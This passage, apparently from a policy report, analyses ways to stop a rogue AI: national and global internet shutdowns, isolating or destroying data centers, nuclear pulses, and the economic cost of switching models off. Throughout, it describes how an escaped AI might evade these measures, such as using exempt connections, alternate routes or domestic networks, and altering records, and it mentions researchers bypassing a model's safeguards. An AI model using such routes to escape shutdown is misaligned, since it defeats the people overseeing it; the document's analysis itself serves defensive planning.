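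Iran could do this because its international traffic passes through two gateways. A state telecom company runs the main one, and a research network runs the other (Madory 2026, *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*). Both times, the authorities left most of the country's main routes in place and blocked traffic with filters. Officials and state media kept unrestricted access through special SIM cards, and selected businesses could later buy it too.

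Ordinary users had only a domestic network with services such as banking and messaging. That network also failed at times in January, though Iran's government maintains that it stayed available. Chatham House's *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) reports that the authorities had targeted it too, and Madory also describes long disruptions. Volunteers with Starlink terminals connected thousands of people, according to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026), though the government was jamming the satellite service in some cities.

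The exceptions would seriously weaken a shutdown aimed at an AI. Iran's government wanted to stop most people from communicating, so it mattered little if a few thousand got through. An AI might need only one exempt connection, perhaps on a bank's or ministry's network that it had already broken into. If the domestic network kept working, the AI could also spread between machines within the country.

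Restoring access took much longer than cutting it. The Daily Herald's *Iran internet blackout tightens military's grip on civilian life* describes how the Revolutionary Guards and the Supreme National Security Council kept the second shutdown going for weeks over the civilian government's objections. Service began to return on 26 May, a day after a task force set up by the president voted 9 to 2 to restore it, according to ASL19's *Who Controls Iran's Internet* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) reports that NetBlocks soon put connectivity at 86 percent of its earlier level, but that traffic was only at about 40 percent.

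### What national shutdowns cost

Uganda's communications regulator ordered a shorter shutdown before the January 2026 election. The estimate of that shutdown's cost uses the same kind of method as the estimates for Iran.

| Shutdown | How traffic fell | Length | Estimated direct cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Most routes gone in about 30 minutes | 5 days | $90 million |
| Afghanistan, 2025 | Two thirds of main address blocks gone in 20 minutes | 48 hours | No reliable estimate |
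| Uganda, January 2026 | Near zero from the start | 101 hours | $16 million |
| Iran, January 2026 | By 90 percent in 30 minutes, to zero in 2¼ hours | About 20 days | About $750 million |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | Sharply, to under 1 percent | 87 days | About $3.3 billion |

Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) gives the figure for Uganda and puts Iran's January losses at $37.4 million a day, or about $750 million over 20 days. The total for the later shutdown is an analyst's estimate in the Washington Examiner's *Iranian communications official says internet blackouts are over*.

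The usual method is simple. ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) gives a version by the fact-checking service Factnameh:

digital economy's share of output × daily output = 4% × $1,016 million ≈ $41 million a day

This assumes that the whole digital economy stops and the rest of the economy is unharmed, but some Iranian apps kept working on the domestic network, and businesses outside the digital sector lost customers and advertising. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated the direct loss at $30 million to $40 million a day and thought indirect losses were about as large.

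NetBlocks' calculator produced the $37.4 million figure, according to Fox News (2026). Like Factnameh's estimate, it starts from the size of the digital economy, so the agreement between the two is weak confirmation. A calculator from the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes internet access, works differently and gave only $1 million a day. The group found that result so implausible that it removed the tool from its website's main menu, as its *Removing links to the NetLoss Calculator* (2026) explains.

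The same formula gives a rough lower estimate for the United States. US output is roughly $85 billion a day, and the digital economy accounts for about 10 percent of it, so a national internet shutdown would cost at least $8.5 billion a day. If indirect losses doubled that, a four-day shutdown would cost $68 billion, compared with $770 billion for a four-day national blackout.

Under the decision rule for shutdowns, spending $68 billion to avert half of a $2 trillion disaster makes sense if there is more than a 6.8 percent chance that the danger is real. If disconnection averted only 5 percent of the damage, because the AI was already running in many places and kept working there, the threshold would be 68 percent.

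### Why the United States and Europe are harder to disconnect

In Egypt, Afghanistan and Iran, a few companies carried most of the international traffic, and they obeyed the government quickly. The United States has no national gateway or filter. Many private companies own the cables and equipment that connect it to other countries, and the large cloud companies have their own private networks. To cut the country off, officials would have to find the right people at each company, persuade or compel them, and check that no route remained open.

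The legal authority for a shutdown is also uncertain. Section 706 of the US Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one, but no president has used it to shut down the internet, and companies could challenge such an order in court. The European Union would have to coordinate 27 governments, each with its own laws and telecom companies, and traffic constantly crosses their borders.

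Even if the United States cut its links abroad, an AI inside the country could still reach many of the machines best suited to running it, so officials would also have to stop domestic traffic. Uganda did this with an order to its mobile operators, and traffic at the country's exchange point fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1, according to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026). The United States would have to give such an order to far more companies.

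A democracy could prepare by building the kind of domestic network that Iran has been developing since at least 2012, so that banks and hospitals could keep working during a shutdown. Madory warns that such measures make shutdowns less damaging for the governments that order them, and therefore more likely. Governments have used shutdowns to hide killings, and Ugandan officials called reports of a planned shutdown false about a week before they imposed one. A later government that wanted to silence protesters could use a shutdown system built to stop a rogue AI.

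### A global shutdown

Vermeer considered three ways of shutting down the global internet to counter a rogue AI: disrupting the routes between networks, the domain name system or the physical connections. His analysis is preliminary, but he found serious limits to each.

| Target | Likely effect | Why the AI might stay connected |
|---|---|---|
| Routes between networks | Most of the internet becomes hard to reach | Most of the largest backbone companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes |
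| Name lookups | Most fail after about a day | Saved answers work until then, and a program can use numerical addresses instead |
| Physical connections | Severe disruption from a small number of sites | Private lines, satellites and the remaining sites still carry traffic |

The internet has no single point of control. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. A few exchange points carry a disproportionate share of the traffic, so closing them would slow the internet badly and might cut off some regions. Vermeer thinks complete physical disconnection could not be done fast enough to be useful, because it would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement among governments.

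Slowing the internet could still help, because defenders might then find the AI's copies faster than it could make new ones. But the AI could send short messages even over a slow connection, while people would lose many of the services they rely on to organize a response. Domain names exist mainly for people's convenience, so losing them could hurt the responders more than the AI.

Vermeer's requirement that the United States act alone makes a global shutdown especially hard. If many governments cut their countries' international connections at the same time, each would have to deal only with its own networks, and Iran has shown that a prepared government can do that in a few hours. Countries that took part would also be isolated from any that refused. But the countries with the most AI chips are poorly prepared to do this, and copies of the AI already inside each country would keep running.

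Any shutdown would also have to end. Before then, responders would have to find and remove the AI's copies without the internet, which many responders normally use to download security updates and instructions. Any copies they missed could resume contact as soon as service returned. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown would at best contain a rogue AI, and that people would need another way to eradicate it.

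### Isolating one data center or one company

Cutting off a single data center from the internet is much easier. The building has a limited number of lines to the outside, its owner knows where they are, and staff can disconnect them without asking another company. Batteries and generators, which complicate a power cut, make no difference. But staff need a complete list of the connections, including spare lines and wireless backups, and need to check afterwards that no traffic is getting through.

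Isolating a data center, like cutting its power, stops users and agents elsewhere from reaching the models inside. The computers keep running, so customers lose less unsaved work than in a power cut, and investigators can examine the AI while its working memory is intact. But the AI also has time to alter records or damage the machines it can still reach.

As with a power cut, staff first need to cancel the AI's jobs across the whole cloud, or block them at the other sites, so that automatic systems do not restart them elsewhere.

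A day without Colossus 2 would cost far less than a national internet shutdown. The lost computing would be worth less than 1 percent of the lower estimate for disconnecting the United States. Other customers at the site would also lose service, but homes, hospitals and businesses elsewhere would stay online.

A developer can also isolate only its own agents by blocking their connections to the outside while the rest of the data center works normally. This is even less disruptive, but unlike disconnecting a cable, it relies on software, which can have gaps like the one that let OpenAI's test agents onto the internet in July 2026.

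Axios reports that companies are now combining several layers of defense to detect suspicious behavior, stop agents and shut down the resources they use. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic block could take effect in seconds, before an agent could copy anything large, but a false alarm could interrupt paying customers just as quickly. Vermeer told USA Today that a kill switch has to work fast and that government staff would find it harder to use than the company running the model would.

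Isolation makes the most sense as the first step in shutting down a site. It takes effect quickly, and staff can easily reverse it if the alarm is false. If the alarm is real, they can save the evidence and then shut the servers down in order, while the AI has no connection through which to escape.

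## Destroying data centers

Isolating a data center or shutting it down in an orderly way requires its owner's cooperation. If the owner is a foreign government, or a company that one protects, other countries cannot order the staff to do it. Some people who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic therefore want states to be ready to destroy such a site. Their proposals mostly aim to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, and would do much less against one that had already escaped.

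### Strikes to enforce a ban

In a March 2023 article in *TIME* magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI models. He wanted governments to close all large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and limit the computing power anyone could use for training, with no exception for militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban.

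Some critics accused him of calling for violence, or even a nuclear first strike. He replied that he meant force by governments under an international agreement, announced so clearly beforehand that it could surprise nobody. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he calls this force "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", and contrasts it with violence by individuals.

Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. He argues that without the strike, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Some historians think the strike instead pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret weapons program.

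Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares have since helped to write the idea into a draft treaty, which their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would join first. Members would move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored sites. They would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 is estimated to have needed in 2023.

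The rules on force are in *Article XII* of the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*:

- A member needs credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence, or is about to.
- Unless time is short, members must first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The attack may aim only at preventing superintelligence, and the attacker may not use it to take territory or change a government.
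- The attacker has to state publicly what it is targeting, why, and what would make it stop.
- The attack must end once the dangerous work has ended.

Members also promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules. But the most likely target is a country that never joined and so never made that promise. A council of members would review each attack afterwards. In MIRI's version, the council would decide unanimously and at first consist of the United States and China, so either could presumably block a finding against itself.

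Governments show little sign of wanting such a treaty. MIRI answers that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss. Even then, the treaty would be poorly suited to dealing with an AI that had already escaped, because a server with eight H200 chips, enough to run a copy of Mistral Large 4, has only half the computing power at which the monitoring rules begin.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

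Threats of sabotage might restrain states even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Their argument has five steps:

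1. A state with sole control of a superintelligence could invent weapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear arsenals might no longer protect them.
2. A state that built a superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger its rivals too.
3. The rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop the project, whether or not they expect its makers to keep control.
4. They are able to, because such a project needs enormous data centers that are easy to find and hard to defend.
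5. A government that understands all this expects to lose its project, so it holds back.

States would begin with espionage and could escalate to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers or power plants, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, but they want large AI sites to be far from cities in case one happens. They also want rivals to be able to inspect one another's sites, so that nobody destroys a data center that only runs a consumer chatbot.

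A state might respond by burying its data center. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, adding chips later would be harder still, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. They suggest that states agree not to fortify their sites, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses.

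Spreading the chips over many sites could be easier than burying them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that neither weapons nor cyberattacks would reach enough of the hardware if it varied in design and belonged to different organizations. The defenders could interrupt a cyberattack simply by turning off the power. Hendrycks and Khoja's follow-up essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), maintains that AI development is highly vulnerable for now, because security at most AI companies is lax and the supply of chips depends on a fragile chain of companies.

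### Would the threat work?

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, which is a nuclear attack. Progress in AI has no equally clear trigger. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. This is the development he and his colleagues worry about most.

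MIRI thinks waiting for a recursion leaves almost no margin for error. Companies also hand research over to AI gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. A foreign government would have to judge this from a distance, when even the developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Inspections would help, but under MAIM states are supposed to secure inspections by threatening to attack, and a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot detect.

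Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise trigger. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on American infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would know if an attack had blacked out the American grid, while a company could automate its last few researchers without anyone outside noticing.

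The two sides also disagree about how much time there would be. Hendrycks and Khoja say that under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, leaving plenty of time to disrupt it. MIRI notes that others think a recursion could run too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so these are forecasts. A state that relied on the slower forecast would lose its chance to act if that forecast was wrong.

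Sabotage may also only delay a project, because developers save their work during training and can return to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have, according to MIRI. In tabletop exercises described in the essay, about a race to superintelligence, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other, which slowed the work but never stopped it. The sample is small, and the designers of the exercises had to decide how well sabotage works.

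A delay may not be much of a deterrent. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it might as well try. A simple calculation shows the problem. Let V be the value a government places on winning, K the cost of the project and s the chance that sabotage stops it. If the government loses only its investment when it fails, trying is worthwhile when

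(1 − s) × V > K

Suppose a government values dominance at $100 trillion and the project costs $500 billion. It would stop only if it thought sabotage had at least a 99.5 percent chance of success. If losing the project also meant a war that cost it another $100 trillion, a chance of about 50 percent would be enough. Threatening punishment beyond the loss of the project is therefore a much stronger deterrent, but it is also more likely to start a war.

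The government's own fear of losing control could matter more than the sabotage. If it thought one successful project in five would escape control, and counted that as a loss of $400 trillion, the expected gain before any sabotage would be 0.8 × $100 trillion − 0.2 × $400 trillion, or zero. But this assumes that a government loses nothing by staying out of the race. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control.

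Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop a determined state. Protecting a project from sabotage costs money that could have gone into research, and a state that carries on despite repeated warnings reveals its intentions. They argue that the danger of escalation comes from the race itself, because states would be tempted to attack one another's projects anyway, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make a mistake less likely. This argument supports having warnings and inspections more strongly than it supports expecting a state to back down after someone attacks its most valuable project.

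MIRI does not rule out force, but it wants the line drawn much earlier, when advanced chips are manufactured or concentrated in data centers, because outsiders can see factories and large buildings more easily than they can judge what a model can do. An earlier line would also leave time for sanctions and talks before anyone considered an attack. However, the world would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, including those from systems that might have been safe.

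In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja cited the continuing US effort against Iran's nuclear program as an example of preemption. Five months later, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and Iranian drones were hitting data centers in neighboring countries.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. This may have been the first time a country targeted commercial data centers in a war. Amazon at first reported only that "objects" had hit one site and caused "sparks and fire", and about 60 of its services in the region went down, according to 404 Media. Amazon later confirmed the drone strikes. Fortune (2026) reported that they had damaged the buildings and cut off power to equipment, and that water from firefighting did further damage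 in some places.

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into zones, which are separate data centers or groups of them that back one another up. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE. The third kept working, but some of its services had trouble because they depended on the other two, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The failures disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery apps, and The National (2026) reported that they also affected government bodies.

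Many customers had planned for the loss of one zone. Those plans failed when two were lost at once, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. Customers are responsible for keeping their own backups farther away. Amazon told them to move their work to other regions, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026). It is unclear how many did so, or how quickly.

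When Google lost power at one building in London, its cloud began moving work elsewhere within minutes. In the Gulf, automatic recovery partly failed because the damage was more widespread. Hitting several sites at once can therefore prevent some of the automatic restarts that make a single power cut less effective. But anyone with a usable backup and a cloud account could still start the same programs on another continent, and an AI company would probably have both.

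Amazon warned early on that the recovery would be "prolonged", Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. Iran then struck the sites again. By the time of an uneasy truce, Amazon indicated on its status page that both regions would need months to return to full operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. By contrast, most services in London were back about six hours after the power failed.

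The damage in the Gulf had mainly regional effects, and the internet as a whole kept working. In 2021 the FBI arrested a Texas man who had plotted to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia because he believed it would knock out about 70 percent of the internet. He may have misunderstood a popular statistic. Vermeer cites an estimate that 50 to 70 percent of internet traffic in 2016 passed through Loudoun County, Virginia. That figure covers all the county's data centers, which belong to many companies, and traffic through one of them can usually take another route. The attack he planned would also have done far less damage than the Gulf suffered.

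### What destruction adds to switching off

A data center that has only lost power can restart within hours. One that has lost its chips, transformers or building cannot, because replacements take a long time to make and install. These are rough figures, and a shortage can make them much longer:

| What has to be replaced | Typical wait | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Several months to more than a year | Chips from the owner's other sites |
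| Large power transformers | About one and a half to four years | A spare, or one taken from another project |
| A large data center building | About one to three years | An existing building with enough power |

A determined owner could beat these times. xAI set up the first part of Colossus 1 in an empty factory in 122 days, but it could buy chips freely. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on a few companies in a few countries, so a coalition that included those countries could refuse to supply replacements for the chips it destroyed. Without such a coalition, destruction may cause a shorter delay than the table suggests.

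The main benefit of destroying a data center is time, but people who control the site can also gain time by keeping the breakers open or removing the chips. Destruction has an added benefit only when the owner would otherwise turn the machines back on and nobody else can get into the building. The draft treaty also allows members to seize chips, which would have the same lasting effect without wrecking the site. However, seizing chips inside a hostile country would require an invasion or something close to it.

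Destruction also costs far more. At $30,000 each, the 1.1 million H100 chips it would take to match Colossus 2 would cost $33 billion, although its newer chips probably cost less for the same power. Leaving the site off for a month would waste about $1.6 billion of computing. If either step would avert half of a $2 trillion disaster, the decision rule gives these thresholds:

- leaving it off for a month: 1.6 / (0.5 × 2,000) ≈ 0.16 percent
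- destroying it: 33 / (0.5 × 2,000) = 3.3 percent

The second figure leaves out the building, the people inside it and the risk of war, so the real threshold would be much higher.

Destroying a data center would not affect copies of the weights stored elsewhere, though they would have less hardware to run on. It would also destroy the logs that investigators need to find out where an escaped AI had gone, so a site that is switched off but intact may be more useful to them.

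Vermeer briefly considered strikes on data centers and power plants but left them out of his study because he thought they would be hard to carry out globally. A strike makes more sense while the most dangerous work is concentrated in a few large buildings, but that is also when the danger is hardest to prove.

### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth could affect electronics over a very wide area. It produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At full strength, the pulse could put about 500 volts across a conductor one centimeter long, enough to ruin many small components. Vermeer examined whether the United States could use such pulses against a rogue AI as a last resort.

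He found that it would take a great many explosions. The pulse from one can reach more than a million square kilometers, but it is strong (at least 75 percent of its peak) over only about 100,000. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

15 million ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

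They could not all go off at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them, and nobody knows how much.

Even at full strength, the pulse might not stop the machines. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken it about tenfold, and concrete or masonry would weaken it less. Vermeer thinks large data centers may be especially well shielded. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would help them survive. He concludes that nobody could know the real effect without setting off such an explosion.

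The power grid is more exposed because its long lines pick up more of the pulse, so a shielded data center might keep running after nearby homes lost power. Radiation from the explosions can also damage or destroy satellites, according to *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Responders might then lose satellite links while phone networks on the ground were also failing.

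Other nuclear powers might also fire back. Vermeer warns that the launch would look to them exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and the United States would have to convince them otherwise very quickly. If it had enough time and trust to do that, it could probably also ask them to switch off their own data centers. He suggests that if officials already knew which sites to target, cutting the power to those sites, or even to a whole region, would do less harm.

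## Economic dependence and the price of switching off

Switching off a known site does much less harm than a war or a regional blackout, but it still does some. The developer loses revenue, and its customers lose work or have to do it more slowly. These losses are mostly financial. Some services may also fail completely, because nobody can do by hand what the AI was doing. Those failures can kill people, and they could make a shutdown so damaging that nobody would order it.

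### What the developer loses

Anthropic's revenue is unusually well documented because the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Dividing that revenue by the number of days it covers gives a rough price for stopping all the company's models for one day.

| Period | Revenue | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $6.4 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $53 million |
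| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $127 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $183 million |

The first three rows come from the filing, as summarized in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). The last row comes from Bloomberg, as cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and is not in the filing. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported an annual rate of more than $65 billion at the end of July, or about $180 million a day. At that rate, a lost day costs Anthropic nearly 30 times as much as it did in early 2025.

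The company would recover some of that revenue as customers caught up on postponed work, but it would still have to pay many of its bills. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is about $100 million a day, which Anthropic would presumably owe whether or not its models were running.

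A shutdown could cost Anthropic's investors much more than the lost sales. They valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, so a fall of even 1 percent would equal about 53 days of revenue. This helps explain why a company might hesitate over a pause that would cost it little in sales.

### What customers lose

Customers' losses depend on how much of their work relies on the model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites a US defense official who said that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. If so, the official could still do the work without Claude, but it would take 12 times as long.

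Heavy use is spreading quickly. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Customers who were already paying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total.

Surveys suggest that most companies are less dependent than this. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of firms already using AI said they used agents at least moderately. In McKinsey's 2025 global survey, 88 percent of respondents said their organizations regularly used AI, but only 39 percent reported any effect on company-wide earnings. A company that has not yet gained much from AI would probably not lose much without it, at least for a few days. But these averages are a poor guide to the companies that depend on AI most. Darren Guccione, who runs the software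 company Keeper Security, points out in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that smaller firms are more likely to rely on the same few leading models, while large ones can afford a wider range.

No one has measured the cost of a long AI shutdown, but estimates exist for other software failures.

| Failure | Estimated cost | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft | Parametrix, an insurer |
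| Amazon cloud, October 2025 | $500–650 million for US companies | Parametrix |
| Microsoft services, November 2026 | About $7 billion worldwide | Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm |
| Halt to US flights, November 2026 | $1.9 billion | Anderson Economic Group |

The estimates for November 2026 come from CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). The Microsoft failure affected about 420 million people, so the $7 billion estimate is roughly $17 per person. Changing that figure by $5 would change the total by $2.1 billion. The Amazon estimate is also uncertain: CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, put the insured losses alone at between $38 million and $581 million.

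The first two rows also show how much the effects of an outage depend on the repair. Amazon's failure interrupted banks, games and payment apps for about 15 hours, but most services could resume once Amazon had fixed its own systems. CrowdStrike, a security company, withdrew its faulty update within 78 minutes, but the update had already crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its loss at $500 million.

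A developer that stopped its models and later restarted them would cause an interruption more like Amazon's. If the AI had also broken into customers' computers, the cleanup would look more like CrowdStrike's.

### When nobody can do the job by hand

Revenue losses grow roughly in line with sales, but the harm from failed services can stay near zero for years and then jump, because it depends on whether people can still work the old way. While a hospital has staff who know the paper procedure, losing the software only slows work. Once those staff and the paper forms are gone, it could stop treatment. Managers may not notice that they have lost the fallback until the software fails.

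Military planning shows how large the gap can become. Shyam Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, whose Maven system the Pentagon uses to organize intelligence and plan strikes. In *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026), he says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is a reduction from 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar sells the system and may be exaggerating, but even a tenth of that saving would tempt an organization to reassign the 50 planners, and it could not call them back in an afternoon if it had to shut the system down.

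The decision rule shows how economic dependence affects a shutdown. Suppose that stopping the AI for a week would avert half of a $2 trillion disaster, and that customers get $3 worth of work for every $1 they pay. For each dollar of revenue the developer loses, customers lose $3 worth of work but save the $1 they would have paid, which adds a net loss of $2 to the developer's. Suppose also that all the developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, together earn $500 million a day, which is only a guess.

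| What stops | Revenue lost per day | Customers' loss per day | Failed services per day | Cost of a week | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer of Anthropic's size | $0.18 billion | $0.36 billion | None | $3.8 billion | 0.4% |
| All frontier models | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | None | $10.5 billion | 1% |
| The same, with some services failing | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion | $60 billion | 6% |
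| All frontier models, ten times the use and deep dependence | $5 billion | $10 billion | $55 billion | $490 billion | 49% |

The $7 billion is roughly the cost of having the Microsoft failure every day, and the $55 billion is half the daily cost of a national blackout. In the last row, a 15-day shutdown would cost more than the $1 trillion it saved, so the rule would require leaving the AI on even if the danger were certain. However, a rogue AI could probably also do more damage in a society that relied on it so heavily, which would lower the threshold.

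As of late 2026, the first two rows seem more accurate than the last. The economic cost alone is a poor reason to refuse a short shutdown of one company's models.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Users suddenly lost access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026. The company released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

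The government acted after Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable to identify software flaws by bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same flaws. If so, withdrawing Fable removed little danger, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and public access returned the next day.

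Anthropic had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but it obeyed the binding order on the day it took effect. This gives some support to the view that governments could make a company stop, although the order came from export law and Anthropic was doing business in the country that issued it.

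Users could turn to older Claude models or to rival companies, and the suspension seems to have done Anthropic little lasting harm. Its revenue rose 45 percent in the next quarter. thezvi considers that slow for Anthropic but mostly blames the slow growth on stronger competition and complaints about its models. During the suspension, the forecasting company FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would sell shares by 21 May 2027 from about 88 to 78 percent. Anthropic filed the paperwork for the sale in October.

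However, Fable had been public for only three days. Few customers could have built anything important on it in that time, let alone dismissed the people who did the work before. The suspension shows that a company can withdraw a new model quickly and survive. Withdrawing an older model that thousands of companies had built into their software would be harder.

### Why the Pentagon took seven months

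The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 and found it much harder to give up. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and gave his department six months to stop using its products.

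Some staff put off giving up Claude because they thought it was better than the alternatives, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Others stopped using it and went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Maven relied on instructions and workflows built with Claude's coding tool. Joe Saunders, who runs the defense contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

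By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Fortune, 2026). In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the figure was about 90 percent for classified systems. The department told the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than a month after its deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed that "these things are not just plug and play" (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

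Accounts of the switch from Claude differ. Michael said in September that all the work on Maven had moved off Claude "months ago", but several people told the BBC that the military was still using it in late September, including for operations against Iran. Sankar said the replacement had no operational impact. Michael and Sankar both have reasons to make the switch sound easy, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors who may have preferred Claude.

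Seven months is probably a poor estimate of how long an emergency shutdown would take, because nobody had told the staff that Claude was dangerous to run, and they were allowed to use it for the first six months. Anthropic could presumably have cut off at least some of their access much sooner, but that would have left the military without a replacement during a war. Michael concluded that depending on a single model had been a mistake.

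### Switching models, and when it fails

The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight models, and Sankar says that people building applications on its systems choose among them. A company that has also prepared to use several models could replace one with another within hours, sometimes by changing a few lines in the controlling program, and its customers might notice little difference. This weakens the claim that businesses could not manage without a dangerous model, provided that other models keep running and have capacity for the extra work.

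Suppose four developers each handle a quarter of all AI work, and each uses 80 percent of its computing capacity. If one stops, the other three can handle about 94 percent of the total. If two stop, the remaining two can handle about 63 percent, and if three stop, the last can handle about 31 percent. Moving work to other developers therefore works well when the problem is in one company's model, but it cannot help if every frontier model has to stop, for example because nobody knows which of them an attacker is using.

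ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. OpenAI blamed a routing error that took about half an hour to fix, while some Grok services were down for three and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Having more than one supplier did not fully protect Cursor, a coding tool that can use several companies' models. It also had problems, which it blamed on the Grok and Claude outages, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

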